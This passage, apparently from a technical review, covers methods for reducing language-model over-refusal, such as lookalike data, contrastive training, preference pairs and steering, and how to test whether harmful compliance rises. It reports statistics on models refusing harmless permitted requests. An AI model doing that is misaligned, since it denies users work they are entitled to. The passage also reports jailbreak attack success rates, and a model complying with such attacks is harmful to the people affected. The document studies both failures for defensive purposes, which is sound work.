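| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | 10.4% | 99.6% | 51.6% | 90.7% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Llama-2, compliant opening | 4.9% | 99.9% | 55.3% | 47.6% | 18.2% | 25.1% |
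| Llama-3, reinforcement learning | 16.8% | 98.5% | 57.1% | 85.7% | 8.2% | 25.3% |

The 248 matched prompts prevented far more over-refusal than the 22,000 ordinary ones, but the models also complied with more harmful prompts. Under reinforcement learning, the method closest to constrained preference training, the share of harmful prompts they complied with tripled. A further test supports the idea that a close match matters. With vaguer versions of the triggers, refusals of general user queries rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while harmful compliance fell from 8% to about 4%.

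Ordinary data may not always do so badly. The Llama-3 fine-tuned with Alpaca as the harmless data refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, which suggests that refusals dominated the training. But Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and it still answered 59% of the OR-Bench lookalikes.

Ordinary harmless data also prevented near-total refusal in Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*. They fine-tuned five models that handle Arabic and tested them on about 12,000 human-written prompts. With refusals alone, every model was refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 30 training steps. With ordinary instructions mixed in, the selected versions did much better:

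| Model | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after mixed training | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4% | 16.5% | 86.2% | 92.3% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8% | 14.0% | 74.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | 79.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% | 22.6% | 71.1% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 18.6% | 69.9% | 92.4% |

Over-refusal fell only in the two models built mainly for Arabic, which started with the highest rates. The harmful-prompt figures count refusals, but a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. In a human audit of 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, 25 were harmful, while others were confused or redirected the user safely.

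### Choosing the mixing share

A small number of lookalikes can have little effect in a large training set. Lu and colleagues added 250 XSTest prompts to their 21,000 examples, or about 1.2%. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 53% of OR-Bench lookalikes, up from 34%, but the rate stayed at 59% for Llama-3-8B and fell slightly for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

*Revisiting Over-refusal* used a much larger share, with 100 lookalikes among 500 examples. After plain fine-tuning on this mixture, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 66% of held-out OR-Bench lookalikes, up from 26%. Its rate of safe responses to a collection of harmful prompts fell from 99.8% to 97.9%. Gemma-7B-it improved on other lookalikes but answered slightly fewer from OR-Bench. The paper has no run without the lookalikes, so the other 400 examples may have contributed to these changes.

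The best share of harmless examples differs between models. When Zbib and colleagues raised that share from 70% to 95%, ALLaM's over-refusal fell from 28.1% to 17.7%, and the model still refused 92.4% of harmful prompts. At 95%, Fanar refused only 79.0% of harmful prompts, so the team chose 80% for Fanar. Like a larger refusal penalty, a larger harmless share can make a model answer prompts that are more likely to be harmful. Developers therefore need to measure both over-refusal and answers to harmful prompts at several ratios of harmless to harmful examples.

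### Separating the prompts inside the model

Lu and colleagues trained a model to represent harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes less similarly before the usual safety fine-tuning taught it to refuse. They used 500 harmful prompts and 250 XSTest lookalikes, and compared the activations (internal numbers) each produced at a middle layer of the model. Training made activations more alike within each group and less alike between the groups, with the most weight on the pairs that were hardest to separate.

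They prove, under several assumptions, that separating the activations lowers an upper bound on the gradient similarity. A lower bound of this kind doesn't guarantee a lower similarity, but their measurements showed that it did fall. The table compares standard fine-tuning, fine-tuning with the 250 lookalikes added, and the contrastive stage followed by standard fine-tuning:

| Model | OR-Bench lookalikes answered: standard | Lookalikes added | Contrastive stage | Safe responses to harmful prompts: standard | Lookalikes added | Contrastive stage |
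|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Using the same 250 prompts in the contrastive stage helped more than using them in the fine-tuning data, and safety changed little on the two larger models. However, the answer quality of these two models fell, and each won only about 46% of comparisons with the standard version.

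*Revisiting Over-refusal* retested the contrastive stage on three other models and found a smaller benefit. Compared with plain fine-tuning, the stage added 3 to 7 points to the share of OR-Bench lookalikes that the models answered. Safe responses on JailbreakBench fell by 2 to 7 points, though that test has only 100 prompts. The researchers also had less reason to tune this stage carefully because their paper proposes a competing method.

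Their own method, GOAL, adds a contrastive loss during fine-tuning and changes how the model learns from lookalikes. If g is the gradient for answering a lookalike and P projects onto the refusal subspace, training uses

g̃ = g − P · g

GOAL's projection removes the part of the update that lies along the main refusal directions, so that learning to answer lookalikes interferes less with refusals of harmful prompts. GOAL answered 70% to 77% of the OR-Bench lookalikes, compared with 58% to 66% for plain fine-tuning on the same data, and its safety was equal or slightly better on both tests. The projection alone beat the contrastive loss alone on OR-Bench in all three models.

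### Ranking an answer above a refusal

Lookalikes can also enter training as preference pairs, with a helpful answer ranked above a refusal. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. For one pair, it minimizes

−log σ(β · [log(π(answer)/π_ref(answer)) − log(π(refusal)/π_ref(refusal))])

The loss falls as the trained model favours the answer over the refusal more strongly than the starting model did.

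*POROver* applies preference optimization to models that are safe but refuse too often, using answers from a stronger model such as GPT-4o. This raised usefulness from 57.6% to 82.1%, and safety stayed at a comparable level. An earlier step, fine-tuning on the stronger model's responses to toxic prompts, had raised usefulness even more, from 11.1% to 57.6%. A developer may therefore gain more from better examples of how to handle harmful prompts than from the preference pairs.

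Zbib and colleagues had less consistent results when they trained models on 10,000 pairs that ranked an answer above a refusal and 10,000 that ranked a refusal above a harmful response. Qwen2.5-7B refused fewer harmless prompts (13.7%, down from 18.6%) but also fewer harmful ones (89.5%, down from 92.4%). Qwen2.5-3B and ALLaM changed in the same way. Llama-3-8B became more cautious and refused more harmless prompts (31.3%, up from 22.0%). The harmless prompts in the training pairs were general requests, so training on prompts that resemble harmful ones might have different effects.

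### How lookalike data can go wrong

Training on a harmful prompt mislabeled as harmless directly teaches the model to comply with harmful requests. If WildGuard caught two thirds of the harmful prompts generated for FakeHarm, and all 157 it removed were harmful, it missed about 80. The second filter would make those errors worse because it keeps only prompts that the model answered. Gupta and colleagues took the same risk with their harmless prompts, because they relied on the source dataset's labels and checked the responses for refusals but not for harm. Running a harm classifier on the responses too would catch some of these mistakes.

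Answers can also be wrong without being harmful. One of López-Ávila and colleagues' harmless test prompts is about the aftermath of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan, which never happened. A refusal check would pass an answer that accepts this false premise. Their training prompts come from the same kind of generator, so they may contain false premises too.

Models can learn to rely on surface cues instead of judging whether a request is harmful. Xue and colleagues removed the harm from a request to break into a filing cabinet by changing it to a request about how to open one "legally and securely". If many harmless prompts contain such reassurances, the model may learn to treat those words as evidence that a request is harmless, and a malicious user can easily add them. In López-Ávila and colleagues' published pairs, the harmless prompts are questions and the harmful ones are instructions.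 A model could tell them apart by grammar alone and still score well on held-out pairs with the same pattern. Including both questions and instructions among the harmless and harmful prompts would remove that cue.

These prompt sets also often cover a narrow range of topics. When López-Ávila and colleagues added verified harmless political prompts to the training data for another version of Qwen3-8B, over-refusal fell from 53% to about 5% on harmless political prompts that resemble harmful ones, but barely changed on the broader XSTest. A set built for one topic may therefore do little to reduce over-refusal in medicine or computer security.

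The same applies to languages and scripts. Zbib and colleagues trained on harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, then tested the models on Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters). Qwen2.5-3B refused only 35% of the harmful Arabizi prompts, while Llama-3-8B refused 57% of the harmless ones. The Arabizi prompts were synthetic, and in an audit the refusal classifier was right on only 77.5% of Arabizi responses, so the exact rates are uncertain.

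## Testing whether harmful compliance has risen

A model can reduce over-refusal by becoming more willing to answer anything that looks suspicious, which also raises harmful compliance. It can also do so by getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which need not raise harmful compliance. A test that counts only refusals of harmless prompts gives the same result in both cases.

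### Readiness and discrimination

Suppose a model gives each prompt a suspicion score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Harmful prompts tend to score higher than harmless lookalikes, but the two groups overlap. The model's readiness to answer depends on the threshold, which a refusal penalty raises according to the earlier formula. Its discrimination between harmful prompts and lookalikes depends on how far apart the two groups' scores are.

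Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, has a standard measure of that distance. It assumes that both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width:

d′ = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of lookalikes refused)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. The table gives invented counts for 100 harmful prompts and 100 lookalikes:

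| Model | Lookalikes refused | Harmful prompts answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 40 | 10 | 1.53 |
| Readier to answer | 10 | 40 | 1.53 |
| Better at telling prompts apart | 10 | 10 | 2.56 |

An over-refusal benchmark would rate the last two models equally, although one of them answers four times as many harmful prompts as the other.

Real remedies usually do some of both, so a rise in d′ doesn't prove that a model is safer. A model that refuses 1 lookalike and answers 15 harmful prompts has a d′ of 3.36, higher than any in the table, yet it answers more harmful prompts than the original model did. A developer therefore needs the counts as well. Also, d′ can't be calculated when a model refuses every prompt in a group or none of them, because z is then infinite.

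### Designing the test

The basic test compares two models that differ only in the remedy. Both should start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps on the same data, except where the remedy changes these. The test needs three kinds of prompt: harmful prompts to measure harmful compliance, lookalikes to measure over-refusal, and ordinary prompts to check whether refusals have spread to requests that don't look suspicious. Harm should be measured even if over-refusal has hardly changed, because Han's miscalibrated refusal cap raised harm while preventing almost no refusals.

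Matched pairs of harmless and harmful prompts make the comparison sharper. One prompt might ask how pharmacists spot a forged prescription, and its partner how to get a forged prescription past a pharmacist. The topic and most of the words are the same, so the model has to respond to the difference in intent. Each pair has four possible outcomes: the model answers only the harmless prompt, both prompts, neither, or only the harmful one. If the model becomes more willing to answer, pairs where it answered neither prompt become pairs where it answers both. If it gets better at telling the prompts apart, it answers only the harmless prompt in more of these pairs, which is the right result. The harmless and harmful prompts must not differ in some consistent but accidental way, as they did in López-Ávila and colleagues' data, where one kind was phrased as questions and the other as instructions.

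The harmful set should also include adversarial rewordings, because people who want harmful help will rephrase a request that fails. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) built training data by pairing plain requests with versions that had extra text around them. Their method trains the model to respond to the second prompt as it already responds to the first. Such pairs can also be used for testing. If a model refuses the plain version and consistently complies with the reworded one, the rewording is responsible, since the underlying request is the same. Harmless prompts should be reworded in the same ways, because a model can learn to refuse a style of writing, as Gupta and colleagues' models did.

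The judge should be a model that played no part in training, because a trained model may have learned to exploit its own scorer's errors, and a judge with the same errors would not detect this. Independent judges can still disagree widely, as two did about one of Han's models, so people should also label a sample of responses to both kinds of prompt, without knowing which model wrote them.

Sample size matters more for harmful compliance than for over-refusal, because the rates are usually lower. If a remedy raises harmful compliance from 2% to 4%, a test needs about 1,140 harmful prompts per model, by a standard calculation, for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce that number. With 100 or 200 prompts, a finding of "no significant increase" is weak evidence that harmful compliance has not risen. A better approach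 is to decide beforehand how large an increase would be unacceptable, then check whether the confidence interval excludes an increase that large.

Testing whether harmful compliance has risen requires several random seeds, because adding prompts doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, ran their main experiments three times. On one set of attacks, the success rate against their version of Llama-3-8B averaged 3.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

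Both error rates must come from the same checkpoint, or saved version of the model. Combining the lowest over-refusal rate from one checkpoint with the lowest harm rate from another would report a result that no single checkpoint achieved. This mistake is easy to make with an adaptive multiplier, which made the model in the 100-prompt example switch between answering every lookalike and answering none.

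A combined score can help choose between checkpoints. Irpan and colleagues ranked theirs by a harmonic mean. For a safety rate s and a helpfulness rate c, it is

2sc / (s + c)

A model that refuses everything scores 0 on the harmonic mean, but not on Kim and Kumar's measure. The harmonic mean still can't replace the separate figures, because rates of 95% and 85% give the same score whichever one is the safety rate.

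### Choosing the prompts

XSTest is a hand-written set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. It is small enough for people to read every response, but a single harmless prompt changes the refusal rate on that set by 0.4 percentage points. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts of this kind, generated by a language model, plus a harder subset of roughly 1,000 chosen because models often refused them. It also includes a set of toxic prompts. FORTRESS covers threats to national security and public safety. It comes closest to the matched design because each of its adversarial prompts has a benign counterpart, but it covers a narrower field.

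Refusal rates from different test sets aren't comparable. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on several sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. On average, the models refused 12.1% of XSTest, 6.2% of a sample from OR-Bench and 40.7% of FalseReject's own test prompts. The ranking of the models also changed. Llama-3.3-70B refused more of XSTest than Llama-3.1-8B did (15.6% against 8.8%) but fewer of the FalseReject prompts (31.5% against 48.1%). The differences are partly due to selection, because the team kept a FalseReject prompt only if at least one of four models refused it. This makes the set useful for exposing over-refusal but a poor way to estimate how often users meet it.

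Ordinary benchmarks have the opposite problem. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested defences on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole response over several passes instead of writing from left to right. One defence adds a safety reminder to the prompt and the other a learned suffix:

| Defence | Refusals of science, maths and coding tasks | Refusals of XSTest lookalikes |
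|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 12.22% |
| Safety reminder | 0.93% | 20.56% |
| Learned suffix | 0.19% | 28.33% |

With either defence in place, refusals averaged under 1% on the standard tasks. On XSTest, the reminder raised refusals by 8 percentage points and the learned suffix by 16, which is 15 and 29 more refusals out of 180 prompts. The suffix did better than the reminder on the standard tasks but much worse on XSTest, so ranking the two defences by the standard tasks puts them in the wrong order.

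The threshold picture suggests why. A maths problem has a suspicion score so low that even a large shift in the threshold leaves it on the same side. Blatantly harmful prompts are just as uninformative, because they score far above the threshold. In one FalseReject baseline, Qwen2.5-7B responded safely to 100% of the prompts in two such sets, yet attacks on the same model succeeded 63% of the time. A remedy could make that model much more likely to answer without changing either perfect score. Only prompts near the threshold show the difference, and a test needs them on both sides.

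### Counting answers instead of refusals

A response can pass a refusal detector without helping the user. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put an emotional statement before a request and left the request unchanged. Models sometimes responded with sympathy and reassurance but never answered the question. A detector that looks for an apology or an explicit "I can't" would probably miss these responses.

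EmoRSS counters the effect by changing the model's activations just before it starts to respond. To see whether fewer refusals meant more help, Miao and colleagues sorted responses to 128 harmless emotional requests into four types: direct answers, answers with empathy, empathetic deflections and refusals. They counted the first two as substantive. The table sets those counts beside the number of refusals implied by the paper's refusal rates, assuming that both measures cover the same 128 requests:

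| Model | Counted as refusals | Not substantively answered | Substantively answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 25 | 30 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 10 | 16 | 112 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 27 | 18 | 110 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 10 | 9 | 119 |

EmoRSS made both models more helpful. But Llama still left 16 requests (12.5%) unanswered, and the refusal count omits at least 6 of them, so the refusal rate is only 8%.

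The error for Qwen is in the other direction. Before the intervention, the refusal count exceeded the number of unanswered requests by 9, so the refusal measure must have included some responses that the annotation treated as substantive. After the intervention, the refusal count fell by 17, while substantive answers rose by 9. Using the fall in refusals to measure the gain in help would overstate that gain by nearly a factor of two.

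Training with a refusal penalty or cap rewards the model for any evasion the scorer misses. EmoRSS has no such reward, so the gap could be wider under a penalty or cap. The remedy is to label responses by what the user received, including for harmful prompts. A response to a harmful prompt may be harmless even if it contains no refusal, and one that opens with an apology may go on to help.

Partial answers need a label of their own. The FalseReject team sorted responses into direct refusals, safe partial compliance and full compliance. Their main measure, the Useful Safety Rate, counts a safe partial answer as a success on every prompt:

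harmful prompts: (refusals + safe partial answers) / all responses

harmless prompts: (full answers + safe partial answers) / all responses

This avoids penalizing a model for reasonable caution about an ambiguous request. However, a model that gave a cautious partial answer to everything, including plainly harmless requests, would score 100% on both. The share of full answers and the Useful Safety Rate differed by 30 to 40 points for the Phi-4 models and by less than 15 for GPT-4o. Reporting all three shares for each kind of prompt would show whether fewer refusals led to full answers or to partial ones.

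### The evidence from FalseReject

FalseReject is one of the best-documented remedies that reduced over-refusal without an apparent rise in harmful compliance. It consists of about 16,000 prompts that look harmful but are not, in 44 categories ranging from threats and fraud to medical and legal advice.

To create these prompts, Zhang, Xu and colleagues had a language model list the people, places, objects and ideas in prompts from existing safety datasets, then used the lists to vary the topics. One model, the generator, wrote a prompt that looked harmful but wasn't, and a second, the discriminator, judged whether it was really unsafe. The generator used the discriminator's reasons to try to fool it in the next round. The team kept a prompt only if at least one of four other models refused it and a further model confirmed that it was harmless. They removed near-duplicates, kept about 15,000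 prompts for training and had people check the roughly 1,100 in the test set.

Each training answer distinguishes a safe reading of the prompt from an unsafe one, responds to the safe reading in detail, explains the risks of the unsafe one and ends with a warning. A conventional language model wrote one version of the answers, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote another that includes its reasoning.

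The team then fine-tuned five base models, which had no earlier safety training. Each learned from 12,000 general examples, either with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The general examples were ordinary instructions in some runs and worked reasoning in others. The results below use the Useful Safety Rate and give the figure without FalseReject first:

| Model and general data | Harmful prompts (Sorry-Bench) | Hard OR-Bench lookalikes | FalseReject test prompts |
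|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 91.8% → 94.7% | 53.3% → 77.5% | 65.5% → 99.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, instructions | 94.7% → 95.6% | 44.6% → 64.7% | 57.4% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 44.4% → 96.7% | 97.8% → 99.9% | 96.7% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 32.9% → 97.8% | 98.3% → 100% | 97.3% → 100% |

With ordinary instructions, over-refusal fell, and safety stayed the same or rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across all five models and four sets of harmful prompts. The two declines were at most one point. The gains on OR-Bench are more informative than those on FalseReject's own test set, which came from the same generator as the training data.

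The reasoning runs are more surprising. Without FalseReject, the two models in the table helped with nearly all the lookalikes but responded safely to fewer than half of the harmful prompts. Adding lookalikes made them much safer, even though all the lookalikes are harmless. The models may have become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, since the training answers describe what an unsafe reading would look like. Or they may have learned to write the same careful two-part answer to every prompt. The Useful Safety Rate can't distinguish between these explanations, because it would count such an answer as a success on every prompt. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also the model that the team recommends for writing the conventional training answers, so it may have favoured their style, though it agreed with the majority of nine human annotators on 92.5% of 500 responses.

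The attack results are a stronger test, because they measure how often an attacker succeeded. The team took 200 harmful prompts and attacked three of the models trained on ordinary instructions:

| Model | Attempts | Successes without FalseReject | Successes with FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 800 | 502 | 466 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 800 | 530 | 508 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 600 | 438 | 414 |

The overall attack success rate fell from 66.8% to 63.1%. It fell in all 11 combinations of model and attack method, so there is no sign that the data made these models more vulnerable. But the attempts reuse the same 200 prompts, so they are far from independent, and the paper doesn't report variation between training runs. For these reasons, a drop of under four points is better read as no increase than as an improvement.

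The models also had weak defences to begin with, since attacks succeeded about two times in three even without FalseReject. A developer therefore can't infer that the same data would leave a well-defended model intact. Other lookalike data often raised harmful compliance somewhat, which is a reason to test this. The form of FalseReject's answers may explain the difference, and a run on the same prompts with plain, direct answers would help to settle that.

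### Cases where harmful compliance rose

Zhang, Chen and colleagues provide a clear counterexample because they tested the parts of their method separately. Their safety training changes how the model represents harmful content internally, while a second loss preserves its existing refusals. They added two changes to reduce over-refusal. The first gives less weight to harmful training examples that most resemble harmless lookalikes. The second puts some unsafe context before the refusal in the refusal examples, which discourages the model from refusing at the first word.

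The table shows attack success on HarmBench and refusals of hard OR-Bench lookalikes. The last column applies the formula for d′ to these rates, treating each successful attack as a harmful prompt that the model answered:

| Model | Training | Attack success | Lookalikes refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Safety training only | 11.67% | 74.67% | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | With added context | 15.42% | 67.78% | 0.56 |
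| Llama-3-8B | With both changes | 11.25% | 41.70% | 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | Safety training only | 11.25% | 49.96% | 1.21 |
| Mistral-7B | With added context | 17.92% | 35.63% | 1.29 |
| Mistral-7B | With both changes | 22.71% | 27.94% | 1.33 |

Added context reduced over-refusal in both models, but d′ barely changed, so the models had mostly become more willing to answer. The percentages are consistent with a test of 240 harmful prompts. If so, Llama complied with 9 more of them, which could be chance. Mistral complied with 16 more, and attack success on a second benchmark also rose in both models, so the pattern is probably real.

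With both changes, Llama refused far fewer lookalikes at almost the same rate of attack success, a sign that it was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the main results, averaged over three runs and a wider range of attacks, attack success fell from 13.7% in the original Llama to 8.6% in this version, and over-refusal fell from 40.3% to 25.4%. The improvement did not carry over to Mistral, where the same combination doubled attack success on HarmBench relative to safety training alone.

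The paper's combined score improves on both models when the context is added, which obscures the loss of safety. The paper describes the score as an equal weighting of safety and over-refusal, but the ablation figures match a plain average of five benchmarks, three of which measure over-refusal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues recommend giving safety a weight of 0.7 to 0.9 for high-risk uses such as healthcare. At a weight of 0.7, adding the context worsens Mistral's score from 16.4 to 17.8 (lower is better).

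Activation steering offers another kind of evidence. It adds a vector to a model's activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. This shows what can happen when someone directly weakens a model's tendency to refuse, though it isn't a training remedy.

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, began with a vector that makes a model refuse more. It reduced harmful compliance but also led to over-refusal. They then adjusted the vector so that the model's activations would match those of the steered model on harmful prompts and those of the unsteered model on harmless ones. The team tested each version on 320 plainly worded harmful prompts and 318 prompts from FalseReject:

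| Model | Version | Harmful compliance | Full answers to lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsteered | 32.50% | 56.29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal vector | 14.06% | 38.36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OPIUM | 27.50% | 61.32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | 25.31% | 43.71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal vector | 15.31% | 38.99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OPIUM | 20.31% | 41.01% |

On Qwen, OPIUM raised harmful compliance relative to the refusal vector but lowered it relative to the unsteered model. The rate was 14.06% with the refusal vector, 27.50% with OPIUM, and 32.50% without steering. OPIUM also produced more full answers than the unsteered model, so it improved on that model in both respects. A developer who already uses the refusal vector would get 73 more full answers to lookalikes, but also 43 more harmful answers.

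The tradeoff was much worse on Llama, where about 6 more full answers came with 16 more harmful ones. Counting safe partial answers as helpful doesn't change this, because the Useful Safety Rate rose by only 2.2 points. Aravindan and colleagues acknowledge that OPIUM gives up part of the safety gain.

Miao and colleagues found a smaller rise in harmful compliance with EmoRSS. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average refusal rate on harmless emotional requests fell from 21.35% to 7.29%, and harmful compliance stayed at zero. On Qwen3-8B, refusals fell from 22.91% to 7.29% and harmful compliance rose from 0.52% to 2.08%. The paper's percentages imply that Qwen went from 1 harmful answer to 4, all on HarmBench, out of what appear to be 128 harmful prompts. Three extra answers could easily be due to chance. The zero on Llama is also uncertain, because a model with a true rate of 2.3% would still have about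 a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 128 prompts.

The danger is clearer with SelfCD, a method in the same experiment that lowers the probability of words associated with refusal while the model writes. On Llama, it cut refusals of harmless requests to 4.69%, lower than EmoRSS did, but raised harmful compliance from 0% to 31.77%. If the experiment had measured only over-refusal, SelfCD would have looked like the better method.

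As a control, Miao and colleagues also moved the activations in a random direction. This raised harmful compliance on Llama from 0% to 7.71% and lowered refusals of harmless requests by less than two points. Disturbing the model can therefore cause some harmful compliance even when the change does not target refusal. An equivalent control for training would fine-tune the model on neutral data for the same number of steps.

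### What developers report

In the biology results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, over-refusal fell from 30.4% in GPT-5.4 to 1.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol, while unsafe responses became somewhat more common. If the card's figures for benign and severe-risk prompts are treated as refusal rates, d′ is 2.3 for GPT-5.4, 3.1 for GPT-5.5 and 3.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models apparently distinguish the two kinds of prompt better and also answer more readily. Under the bell-curve assumption, GPT-5.6 Sol could have kept GPT-5.4's unsafe rate of 3.9% with an over-refusal rate of about 1.7% instead of 1.1%. The calculation is rough, because a safe response to a harmful prompt needn't be a refusal and the harmless prompts may not match the harmful ones, but it suggests that most of the fall in over-refusal didn't depend on accepting more unsafe responses.

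OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved in both policy compliance and helpfulness, which is the pattern one would hope for. However, a better policy compliance score can reflect milder failures and better refusals as well as fewer harmful answers.

Neither card can show what caused the changes. Successive models differ in their pretraining, size, reasoning, safety policies and training data, and any of these could make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A more capable model might understand a user's intent better even if its refusal penalty stayed the same. To show that a particular remedy worked, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it and publish both error rates for each version. Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison of safe-completion and refusal training came close to this.
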